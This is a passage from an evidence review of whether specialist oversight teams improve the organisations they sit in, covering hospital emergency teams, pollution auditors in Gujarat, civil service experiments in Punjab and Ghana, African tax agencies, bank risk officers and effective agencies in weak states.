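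This trial came closer than the geriatric and stroke trials to testing whether a specialist team improves an institution, because it measured results across each hospital. But it compared only 23 hospitals, which differ a good deal from one another. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, suggested that the trial might have been too small to detect a real benefit. It also pointed out that ward staff referred only a minority of the patients who met the criteria.

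Staff had called the team to 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. If staff called the team at a similar rate before the other events, a team that prevented half of the crises it attended would have reduced the total by only 15 percent. The observed difference was 9 percent. The trial is therefore consistent with both a skilled team that staff seldom called and a team that made no difference. The distinction matters less to a hospital deciding whether to set up such a team, because its own ward staff would have to make the calls.

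The comparison hospitals may also have had a similar service already, if their cardiac arrest teams went to patients whose hearts had not yet stopped. Earlier studies in single hospitals had favoured emergency teams, but most of them compared results before and after the team arrived. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over time across the two groups of hospitals combined. In a before-and-after study of one hospital, that fall would probably have looked like an effect of the new team.

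*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* reanalysed the MERIT data, which covered 741,744 patients, and found fewer adverse events where a larger share of calls came early. This is weak evidence that better coverage would have saved lives, because the analysis counted a call as early only if it was not associated with a cardiac arrest or death. A hospital with few arrests, for whatever reason, would therefore have a larger share of early calls even if its team did nothing.

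Hospitals adopted the teams anyway. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* reports that a consensus conference recommended them in June 2005, the month MERIT was published, and that an American campaign to save 100,000 lives included them among its six measures. Every MERIT hospital that had introduced a team still had it in 2006. Doctors and nurses may have valued the help for reasons the trial did not measure. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, hospitals might also have kept the teams because a good hospital was by then expected to have one.

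One way to increase low coverage is for specialists to review cases without waiting for the host to ask. *Short communication and clear content of geriatric recommendations matter* describes a hospital where geriatricians used to see heart patients only when a cardiologist requested it. From February 2018, they routinely assessed every heart patient aged 85 or over within 48 hours of admission. This widened coverage, but the cardiologists still decided whether to follow the geriatricians' advice.

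### Infection control and the power to withhold a drug

Infection control teams work across a whole hospital and usually leave treatment to others. The largest early study of them, SENIC, compared infection rates in a representative sample of American hospitals in 1970 and in 1975–76. In 1985, Robert Haley and colleagues reported that infections had fallen by 32 percent in hospitals with the most effective programmes and risen by 18 percent in those without effective programmes. The successful programmes tracked infections systematically, had a trained physician, employed one infection control nurse for every 250 beds, and told surgeons the infection rates among their own patients.

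Those surgeons kept control of their operations, so SENIC seems to contradict the finding that advice achieves little. But SENIC was not randomised. Each hospital chose its own programme, and one that paid for enough infection nurses in the early 1970s was probably better managed in other ways. Haley's team adjusted for the differences it could measure, but willingness to act on bad news would have been hard to measure. Hospitals also rarely made the effort. Haley's team estimated that infection control was preventing only 6 percent of the country's hospital infections, when it could have prevented about a third.

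Antibiotic stewardship comes closer to testing the power to block decisions. Stewardship teams try to stop doctors from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, because overuse encourages resistant bacteria. Some teams persuade doctors through teaching, reminders and comments on past prescriptions. Others restrict certain drugs, which the pharmacy will not release until a specialist approves. Under restriction, the ward doctors still run the ward, but the specialists can block prescriptions for those drugs.

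The Cochrane review led by Peter Davey, published in 2017, covered 221 studies of programmes to improve antibiotic prescribing in hospitals, 58 of them randomised trials. The programmes raised the share of patients treated according to the hospital's antibiotic policy from 43 to 58 percent in the 29 trials that measured it. Patients took antibiotics for about two days less, and death rates did not rise. Restricting what doctors could prescribe improved compliance, and so did help such as advice and feedback, which the review called enablement. Restriction worked better when teams combined it with enablement.

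In an earlier edition of the review, restriction had a greater effect on prescribing than persuasion after one month, but there was no reliable difference after a year. The power to block prescriptions may therefore matter most when a hospital needs quick results. Some studies in the 2017 review also reported that restriction delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and ward doctors. A doctor who resents the specialists may avoid consulting them about other patients. In that case, doctors would follow the team's advice on restricted drugs more often, but the team would advise on fewer other patients.

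### How far the results apply to weak organisations

Ward doctors disregarded about a quarter to a third of visiting geriatricians' advice, even though both wanted the patient to recover. A ward doctor may disagree about treatment, or be busy or proud, but seldom gains anything by leaving a patient ill. Managers who profit from a fault would probably disregard more of a specialist team's advice.

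The benefits of control may be harder to transfer to oversight teams. Hospital managers gave geriatricians and stroke specialists their own wards because they expected those wards to serve the hospital's existing goals. On Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, an organisation that does not want its faults corrected would not give its critics the same control. The trials could not test specialist teams in such an organisation, because the hospitals wanted their patients to recover.

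We can learn more from the trials about host organisations that lack skill, though most trials took place in rich countries with competent general wards. *Interventions for acute stroke management in Africa* found one study of a stroke unit, in a South African hospital where only 16 percent of the unit's patients had a brain scan. Sixteen percent of the unit's patients died in hospital, compared with 33 percent of those on the general ward. This suggests that specialists with their own ward can help even where equipment is scarce. But the study used past records of only 195 patients, who were not randomly assigned, so one group may have been more ill than the other.

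Displacement could distort even the randomised results. If a new stroke unit hired the best nurses from the general wards, patients on those wards would receive worse care. A trial comparing the two groups would then exaggerate the unit's benefit, because part of the difference in outcomes would come from harm to the comparison patients.

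## Field experiments with auditors and civil servants

Factory owners in the Indian state of Gujarat saved money by polluting, whereas nobody in the hospital trials gained by leaving a patient ill. The owners also chose and paid the auditors who measured the pollution. Economists changed the auditors' incentives in a randomised experiment. Another experiment, in Punjab, Pakistan, gave purchasing officers some of their monitors' authority, and a third trained civil servants in Ghana to propose improvements.

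### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures air and water pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and gave them only a cursory review.

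The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, 233 of them had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random, while the other 240 kept hiring their own. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, and engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

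Towards the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings in both groups. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 7 percent of airborne-particle readings as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. For every 100 violations the engineers found, auditors reported about 35 under the old system and 86 under the new one.

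The reform did not increase the share of plants that submitted audits. About three in ten of the reformed plants submitted none each year, much the same as before the experiment. In the comparison group, the dirtiest plants appeared especially likely to submit none.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports from the two groups of plants. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant. Better auditors moving to the reformed plants cannot explain this. Differences in how much the plants polluted are also an unlikely explanation, because the reformed plants were chosen at random. When the researchers also accounted for the engineers' readings, the same firms still appeared more honest at reformed plants, but that estimate was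 too imprecise to rule out chance.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread around their average) lower at the reformed plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

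The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the regulator's penalties may explain why. When it acted against plants more than ten times over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their power more than 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for plants less than one and a half times over. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

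The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. The accuracy bonus probably had an effect of its own, because reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the auditors of all the reformed plants became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed to the rise.

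The results fit Tirole's account of collusion between checkers and the people they check. The reform took away the plant's power to reward a lenient auditor and, in the second year, paid auditors more for accuracy. But it lasted only two years, and with more time the engineers who checked the auditors might have begun colluding with them.

### Purchasing officers and slow monitors

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with the government of Punjab and 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for public offices in 26 districts. A separate official monitors the officers and must approve their purchases. The researchers gave some officers part of the monitor's authority, offered others a financial reward for good performance, and gave a third group both.

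Bandiera and colleagues found that officers who received only the extra authority paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect on average, but it worked where the monitor did not delay approvals.

This pattern makes sense if either the officer or the monitor can hold up a good purchase. An officer with a slow monitor may find a good price in October and still be waiting for approval in June. A reward for low prices does little for that officer, who needs the authority to go ahead. With a prompt monitor, the price depends more on how hard the officer looks for a bargain, which a reward encourages. Records of officers' time support this explanation. Those with more authority spent more time on procurement, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, but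 the extra time lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the 9 percent saving, because the researchers randomly chose which officers gained authority but not which districts had slow monitors. Districts with slow monitors may also have had worse suppliers or less experienced officers.

The Punjab results weaken the case for giving a specialist team the power to block decisions without checking how it uses that power. The monitors' approval was meant to protect public money, but some monitors used it in ways that raised prices. The government would have paid the higher prices whether a slow monitor was lazy, overcautious or hoping for a bribe. The experiment did not test removing monitors altogether, and officers who expected no checks might have behaved differently.

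### Training one official or the whole division

A trial in Ghana came closer to testing spillover. In *Can training improve organisational culture?*, Azulai, Rasul and colleagues tested whether short training for mid-level officials in central government would change the divisions they worked in. According to the trial's registration, *Training for Productivity* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017), nearly all senior civil servants below the rank of director attend a two-week course every few years, because they cannot be interviewed for promotion without it. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers replaced six hours of this course with practical exercises in which officials identified a problem in their own division, wrote a plan for dealing with it and acted out how colleagues might respond. The comparison group took the usual sessions.

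The researchers also picked some participants at random and trained their entire divisions together for a day, using similar material. Preliminary slides from December 2019, *Experimental Evidence from Ghana's Civil Service* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams), list 146 officials who took the new individual training and 301 who took the standard version. Another 561 took only the division training, which 175 of the individually trained officials also attended.

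Six to 18 months later, individual training had improved workplace culture and performance, while training whole divisions had no effect on either. The World Bank's *Evidence Based Training for Civil Servants* adds that officials processed files more correctly and that teams were more likely to finish their tasks. According to the 2019 slides, knowledge test scores rose by 0.7 standard deviations on the standard material, and the new material added another 0.4.

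The researchers had expected that training a whole division might work better, because a lone trainee would return to colleagues who had not heard the new ideas. Imran Rasul, one of the economists who ran the trial, explained the opposite result in an interview with Singh (2026), *Imran Rasul On The Economics Of Poverty Alleviation*. Officials trained alone, he said, tended to suggest small changes they could make themselves. At one ministry, for example, booking a conference room took several layers of approval, while a neighbouring ministry used a sign-up sheet on the door. Divisions trained together preferred to discuss problems nobody in the room could solve, such as their budget from the finance ministry. They did so even when the head of the division was absent, and some divisions performed slightly worse after the training. *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari,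 Rasul and colleagues, 2025), apparently a later account of the same trial, reaches much the same conclusion.

A companion study, *Innovation, voice, and hierarchy in the public sector*, supports the view that hierarchy was the obstacle. It drew on 744 plans for improvements and 51 interviews, and found that most officials had useful ideas. Their supervisors' hostility to new ideas was the main barrier to speaking up.

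Career incentives could also explain part of the difference. According to Rasul and colleagues, promotion interviews for officials who took the new individual training covered their plan and what they had done about it. Their slides describe no such arrangement for officials trained only with their division. If there was none, the individually trained officials had a stronger personal reason to carry out their plans.

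### Did the rest of the division improve?

A division's average performance can rise without any spillover. If one of its eight members attends the course and improves by eight points, the average rises by one point even if nobody else changes. The claim of spillover therefore depends on whether the trainee's colleagues also improved, or on work that the trainee and colleagues had to do together.

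The improvement in completed team tasks suggests that the benefits of training spread to trainees' colleagues, though an energetic trainee could have finished some of the tasks alone. Daniel Rogger, another of the trial's economists, goes further in *Evidence to Build Leaders and Coalitions for Reforms* (2025), concluding that a single innovator improves the climate for everyone in the division and raises the quality and quantity of its work.

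In preliminary results from 2019, Rasul and colleagues found no evidence that either kind of training had improved the quality of management anywhere. This need not contradict the more encouraging later findings, because staff could become more open to ideas while their managers set targets and tracked progress as badly as before. But management matters a great deal for oversight, since managers usually decide whether anyone corrects a fault.

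The slides also include tentative evidence of displacement. Officials sat a test at the start of the division training, and those who had already taken the new individual course generally outscored their colleagues. Trainees scored higher the longer ago they had taken the course, while their colleagues scored lower, especially if the trainee was a manager. The researchers suggest that colleagues had left it to the trainee to work out how to improve things. But each division had a say in the date of its training, so divisions that waited longer may simply have been busy or badly organised.

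Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, found clearer spillovers from a randomised training programme for frontline workers in a Colombian government agency. The trained workers produced more, and so did their bosses. Emails and a survey suggested that the workers were asking for help less often, which gave their bosses more time for their own work. A specialist team that handles difficult questions for managers could help in the same way, but managers might not use the extra time to check for faults.

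In *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018), many officials were badly mistaken about basic facts relevant to their work. Briefings reduced their errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, but how well the briefings worked depended on the incentives officials faced in their organisations. A newer trial in Ghana may show more about management. In the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economists' trials, the researchers describe poor practice across Ghana's civil service in setting clear targets, monitoring progress and rewarding good performance, and ask how governments can improve it.

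### Skill, incentives and independence

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported far more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them, so more skill would have done little to correct their false reports. Training helped in Ghana, where officials had ideas but needed practice in developing them and presenting them to superiors. The changes they made were mostly small and threatened nobody, such as a sign-up sheet for a conference room. Supervisors can accept changes like these much more easily than a finding that they approved something dangerous.

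Gujarat's auditors became independent of the plants, but engineers checked their work and, in the second year, the auditors' pay depended on the results. Punjab's monitors had power over the purchasing officers, and some monitors could apparently delay purchases without facing consequences. A specialist team probably needs protection from the people it checks and someone else to check its own work.

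None of these experiments tested a permanent specialist team inside an organisation that did not want to be checked. The auditors in Gujarat faced unwilling plants, but they were outsiders who visited for about three days a year and whose reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. The officials trained in Ghana were permanent insiders, but they had no duty to inspect anyone's work. All three experiments also had support from above: the regulator in Gujarat, the provincial government in Punjab and the head of the civil service in Ghana.

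Researchers need permission to run an experiment, so organisations that resist scrutiny will seldom appear in one unless a higher authority makes them take part. A ministry could, for example, place permanent audit teams in a random half of its regional offices and have outsiders measure faults in all of them. That would show whether a team can improve an unwilling office under a willing ministry, but not under an unwilling one, which would be unlikely to agree to the experiment.

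## Statistical comparisons of tax agencies, banks and aid projects

Researchers who cannot run an experiment on a whole government or bank can still compare those that set up a specialist team with those that did not. These comparisons can cover dozens of organisations over several decades, including some that had little wish to improve. But the organisations usually chose whether to have a team, so whatever led them to set one up may also explain any improvement. For example, a government that becomes serious about tax may create a new tax agency and close loopholes in the same year. Revenue will then rise even if the agency achieves nothing.

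### Tax agencies outside the finance ministry

Since the 1990s many African governments have moved tax collection from the finance ministry to a semi-autonomous revenue authority, an agency with its own legal status that collects taxes and customs duties. It usually has more freedom over hiring and budgets than a ministry department. Supporters expected it to resist political interference, and hoped that people would pay more willingly if they trusted the collector. Like the specialists on a stroke unit, its staff do the work themselves and do not have to persuade anyone else to do it.

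*Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom, 2018) reports that early studies of semi-autonomous tax agencies mostly found revenue gains. In Peru, for example, municipalities with such an agency collected more tax than those without one. Ahlerup, Baskaran and Bigsten (2015) found that African countries collected an extra 1.5 percent of national income, about a tenth of the usual tax revenue, in the first two years after creating these agencies, but the gain did not last.

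Dom suspected that these studies had mistaken a recovery in revenue for an effect of the reform. On average, tax revenue dipped about four years before a new authority opened. Most likely, the shortage of money pushed governments into reform, often with donors pressing for it. Suppose a country normally collects 15 percent of national income in tax, but collects only 12 percent in three of the ten years before its authority opens. Its average for those ten years is 14.1 percent. If revenue then returns to 15 percent and stays there, a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 0.9 percentage points that would have happened without the authority.

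Dom studied 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2015, of which 21 created an authority. The estimated gain was 9.4 percent in an analysis that ignored past revenue, but it fell to 1.1 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once Dom controlled for the previous year's revenue.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1.1 percent is the gain in a single year, and in Dom's model 78 percent of any gain carries over into the next. A permanent authority would therefore gain 1.1 percent at first, another 0.9 percent in the second year, and about 5 percent in total in the long run. The uncertainty grows in the same way, so the data are compatible with a long-run effect anywhere from a loss of about a tenth to a gain of more than a fifth. On this model alone, Dom's result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of no effect.

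Dom's other main model, which lets the effect differ between countries, is more informative. In that model, only about 27 percent of a gain carries over. This implies a long-run gain of 1.4 percent and makes anything above about 6 percent unlikely. The early estimates were therefore probably too high, though a small benefit remains possible.

To deal with other shared causes, Dom looked for something that made reform more likely without affecting revenue directly. Britain promoted revenue authorities abroad, whereas France preferred centralised administration, so a country that received more of its aid from Britain was more likely to create one. Dom again found no effect when using only the differences in reform that donors' influence could explain. But this estimate is compatible with a loss or a gain of a third, so it adds little.

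Jeppesen (2021), in *What we hoped for and what we achieved*, examined 48 African countries from 1980 to 2016 and found that the authorities raised more direct tax, such as income tax, but not more indirect tax or more tax overall. Dom's first model also showed a rise in direct tax, of about 6 percent in a single year, but the second did not. A better agency might well increase income tax revenue most, since officials have to find each taxpayer and assess what they owe. The evidence for a rise in direct tax is weaker than the evidence against a large rise in total revenue.

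Successes and failures can also cancel out in an average. Dom had no data on how independent each authority was in practice, and governments sometimes reversed the reform. Some earlier studies counted Ghana as having had an authority continuously since the 1980s, although the government took its revenue agencies back into the finance ministry in 1991. Case studies of individual authorities can show such reversals better than a yes-or-no variable.

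Dom also tested whether creating an authority affected the wider government, using ratings of corruption across the public sector and among political leaders. Neither rating changed detectably, so the results don't support the hope that one well-run agency makes the rest of the state more honest. However, the ratings change slowly and cover so many offices that they could easily miss improvement in a few neighbouring departments.

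### Banks that gave their risk officers more standing

A bank risk officer's job is closer to oversight than a tax collector's is. A chief risk officer is responsible for tracking how much the whole bank could lose, including on deals its traders and lenders want to make. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies (firms that own banks), which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

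The researchers scored each bank every year on six items from its public filings. Four were whether the bank had a risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people in the firm, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board committee that oversaw risk had at least one independent director who had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. The researchers used a statistical method that weighted the items by how they varied together, so they did not have to decide which mattered most.

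Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. The main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of days in the year. In the crisis, this fall was about 11 percent smaller for a bank one standard deviation higher on the index. From 1995 to 2010, the average fall was 4.7 percent, and a bank one standard deviation higher would have had a fall of between 4.1 and 4.4 percent, depending on the method.

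It is less clear what the risk officers did to produce this. Banks with high scores at first appeared to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer detectable after Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more carefully for bank size. When they split the index, smaller share-price falls and a lower share of bad loans were associated mainly with the quality of the board committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with the risk officer's relative pay. The crisis results may therefore be due more to directors who understood finance and met often than to the officer's rank. Such a board could also act as the officer's patron.

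One objection is that cautious banks both avoid dangerous deals and respect their risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks that suffered most during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them any faster than other banks. Their attitude to risk seems not to have changed after the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for permanent differences in caution by comparing each bank with itself in other years. Banks whose scores rose tended to have less extreme losses the following year. However, a bank might become more cautious and strengthen its risk function at the same time. Most banks had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, so the researchers used the average change among other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score. A bank's own shift in caution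 could not have caused the changes at its peers. Banks with higher predicted scores still had less extreme losses.

This answer is only partly convincing because banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar supervision, which could affect their risks in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that changing attitudes to risk probably explained some of the relationship but could not explain all of it.

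### Banks that a law forced to add risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, provided a better test. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and the rules under it required those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had both, but others had to add them, which is close to placing a specialist team in an organisation that did not ask for one.

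*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 banks that were required by law to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. The law's other requirements, such as stress tests, applied to both groups, so the researchers hoped their effects would cancel out. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell substantially in both groups after 2010, but it fell no further in the banks with new committees.

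The result for risk officers looked worse. Compared with banks that already had a risk officer, banks that had to appoint one became riskier, by 23 percent of the typical bank's risk. But only four banks had to appoint one, and the comparison banks' risk had risen more during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards. This would make the new risk officers look worse than they were, through the same kind of recovery that had exaggerated the benefits of African tax agencies. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent harm was no longer detectable.

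They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, because a bank just above it should closely resemble one just below it except for the legal duty. Among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, they found no difference in risk. There were too few banks near the $50 billion line to test risk officers in the same way.

The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary by the same researchers, reports that they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. Three percent showed significantly lower risk where the bank had to comply, 14 percent showed higher risk and 83 percent showed no effect. Chance alone would produce a few results in each direction,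 so the 3 percent is not evidence of a benefit. The 14 percent is harder to attribute to chance, but the 120 analyses reuse the same banks, so they are not 120 separate pieces of evidence.

These results do not flatly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's. Under their broad definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so their later comparisons mostly concern how much standing the officer and the committee had. The Dodd-Frank studies mainly measure whether a bank had them at all. The rules required the officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but could not make the chief executive listen, and the researchers could not check from public filings whether banks had followed the reporting requirement.

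Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that banks may have filled the new posts without giving them any power, which would be decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. They also suggest that closer monitoring may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The Dodd-Frank result is least open to the objection about a shared cause, because lawmakers, not the banks, decided which banks had to set up committees. It is good evidence that compulsory committees did not greatly reduce risk, but much weaker evidence about the effect of respected risk officers. The evidence in favour of those officers still comes from banks that chose to respect them.

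### Traders who may have relaxed

A risk officer could also make a bank riskier if other managers stopped checking their own decisions. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer made much more use of the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), but no more use of the older, safer kinds.

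Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, offer two explanations. The first is that the officers had their own agenda. Risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom, when few people feared a disaster, and had begun to promote themselves as able to increase profits for a given amount of risk. The second, which they call organisational licensing, is that trading managers policed themselves less once somebody else had that job. This would lower r, the ordinary reviewers' catch rate in the escape formula.

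The derivatives figures fit both explanations, but they record what banks bought and don't measure how carefully traders checked it. A bank that planned to expand its derivatives business might also hire a risk officer first, so the plan would explain both the hire and the expansion. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions, as one would expect if banks hired this way. Pernell also points out that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble. Differences in risk officers' aims, or in how closely chief executives and investors supervised them, could explain that.

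The study therefore gives a plausible example of displacement but does not establish that it happened. Giving the officers more authority would not have helped if they themselves favoured the risky contracts, because promotion would have made them more powerful advocates for those contracts.

### Officials who leave to work for donors

Foreign donors can cause displacement too, because they often want capable local people to manage the projects they fund, and the most capable may already work for the government. *Aid Dependence and Governance* (2000) discusses this as "poaching", alongside the related practice of bypassing the government. A donor that runs its project through a separate office may get a well-managed project, but a ministry may lose the person who kept its accounts in order.

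*Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients* (Knack and Rahman, 2007) models a donor's decision to hire administrators away from the government. The donor benefits from a better-run project, but the harm to the civil service affects every project in the country. A donor has more reason to limit this hiring if it funds many of those projects or cares whether other donors succeed.

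Suppose that hiring a senior official away from a ministry raises the value of a donor's project by 20 but reduces the value of the country's other projects by 100 in total. A donor that funds 60 percent of those other projects would lose 60 and gain 20, so it leaves the official in the ministry. A donor that funds 5 percent would lose only 5, so it makes the hire. Twenty small donors can each make a sensible decision for their own project and together leave the ministry without its best people.

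Knack and Rahman tested the prediction on aid-receiving countries between 1982 and 2001. The quality of the bureaucracy tended to decline more where many donors each provided a small share of the aid. This fits the poaching model, but war or economic collapse could both attract many donors and damage the civil service. Many small donors could also weaken a ministry without hiring its staff, by taking up their time with separate reports and meetings. Shared causes are a greater concern here than in the Dodd-Frank comparison because no outside rule set the number of donors.

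In a later paper, *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*, Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa report that having many donors has few harmful effects on economic growth, school enrolment or the quality of the bureaucracy, except in countries that lack administrative capacity. That would make sense if a ministry with only two able accountants cannot replace one who leaves.

Higher pay can cause similar harm even when nobody leaves the government. Mukherjee and Manning (2002) warn in *Salary Top-ups*, a World Bank note, that payments above the normal civil service scale, which they describe as widespread in developing countries, can draw scarce skills away from essential posts. A weak organisation that pays a premium to staff a specialist team may therefore take people from its own accounts office or inspection department.

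## Case studies of effective agencies in weak states

Averages across dozens of countries can hide an agency that worked well for fifteen years and then declined. Researchers who follow a single agency can often establish when it was at its best, who protected it and what changed. Most of this work concerns "pockets of effectiveness", which are agencies that work well in badly run states.

Effective agencies in weak states have a long history. Leonard (2008), in *Where Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States*, notes that the British navy was a professional force more than a hundred years before reform reached the army, which was incompetent and riddled with patronage (giving posts to friends and supporters). Reform took another 50 years to reach the civil service. Good practice can evidently stay in one agency for more than a century without spreading to others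 under the same government. In Brazil, the military dictatorships had model agencies for promoting industry while their social services were in disarray.

### Why rulers protect some agencies and neglect others

In a 1990 study of Brazil, the political scientist Barbara Geddes attributed the pattern to politicians' incentives. A president needs competent officials to carry out projects that voters will remember, but also needs government jobs to reward the supporters who keep the president in office in the short term. Hiring on merit everywhere would leave no jobs for those supporters. A president can partly meet both needs by protecting a few important agencies from patronage and giving supporters jobs in the rest.

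If Geddes is right, a president can hire on merit at a development bank because other ministries still have jobs to give out as patronage. If the bank's practices spread to those ministries, they would threaten the arrangement that sustains the bank, so the president would have a reason to prevent that.

Brazil's high-performing agencies depended heavily on political protection. According to research reviewed by Hickey, the authoritarian government of Getúlio Vargas set up a series of partly independent agencies from 1937. They answered directly to the president, who appointed technical experts to run them, and were funded outside the regular budget. Several high-performing agencies, in fields such as oil, electricity and statistics, were protected under Vargas but lost ground when civilian rulers and multi-party politics returned.

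*Can 'Pockets of Effectiveness' trigger public sector transformation in Africa?* (Roll, 2011) gives a similar account of two Nigerian agencies, the food and drug regulator and the anti-trafficking agency. In both cases the president, or someone close to the president, wanted one particular job done well. Each agency then received political protection, strong legal powers, freedom to run itself and a capable director. Roll regards the director as essential, but thinks even an outstanding one would have failed without the political support.

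Both agencies could prosecute offenders themselves, so they did not have to pass their findings to ordinary law-enforcement bodies, which might have delayed or ignored them. This solved much of the problem that visiting teams in hospitals had faced in getting their findings acted on. It also motivated staff, who could see their investigations get results.

The directors worked hard to keep their protection. They negotiated with the president for better laws, fought for their budgets and raised money through fees. They also needed allies among journalists, charities and diplomats, but had to keep the president from feeling pressured by those allies.

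Roll's preliminary analysis covered two agencies that had succeeded, so it cannot show how often agencies failed even when the president wanted them to work and gave them money and a good director.

### Five explanations and the evidence for them

By 2008 researchers had proposed so many causes of agencies' success that Leonard listed them in five groups. An agency may do well because of its managers, the kind of work it does, how reformers tried to improve it, the country's political institutions, or the interests of people in power. All five could be partly true, but they lead to different advice. Donors can train managers almost anywhere if management matters most, but if the interests of people in power matter most, donors should first look for an agency that those people want to succeed.

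The explanation based on the kind of work an agency does predicts success where the agency's benefits are intense, immediate, easy to identify and concentrated on a group that knows its own interests. A government vet who cures a farmer's cow meets all four conditions, and the farmer will complain if the vet stops coming. A safety office that prevents an accident meets none of them except perhaps intensity, because the people it saves don't know who they are. On this view, a state should find it harder to sustain a good oversight body, such as an inspectorate, than a good veterinary service. However, Leonard found parts of the theory hard to apply, and the political scientist Merilee Grindle did not find that an agency's function predicted its success well.

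Milton Esman and Norman Uphoff provided the best numerical evidence that management matters. They analysed 150 local organisations working on rural development and found that managerial factors were more strongly associated with performance than their surroundings were. But they could include only organisations that someone had already documented, and they excluded government agencies. A farmers' association may need less political protection than a tax office, since it has fewer jobs and contracts for politicians to give away.

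Uphoff told Leonard in 2007 that later collections of successful cases gave no sign that an agency's place in the government structure affected its performance. This is weaker evidence against the political explanation than it seems, because two agencies can have the same position on an organisation chart when the president trusts only one of their directors. Collections of successes also leave out the agencies that failed for lack of such trust.

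Leonard doubts that management fully explains why some agencies are effective, based on decades of foreign aid. Almost every donor-funded project to strengthen an agency tries to introduce standard good practice, such as rewarding staff for performance, and the record of these projects is dismal. Either the practices don't work by themselves or the political setting stops managers from using them.

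Leonard also regards formal autonomy as an illusion, because almost every public body needs money, laws or cooperation from the rest of the state. An agency has to earn its freedom by convincing powerful groups that its independence is useful to them. This may be easier if its staff could get good jobs outside government, since they would then be freer to refuse improper requests.

Little of the research could be used to compare these explanations, because nearly all of it covered a few cases chosen for their success. Barbara Grosh avoided this problem by examining every agricultural parastatal (a state-owned company or board) in Kenya over 20 years. Some were exemplary, although performance was generally poor.

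### Four good offices in Ghana

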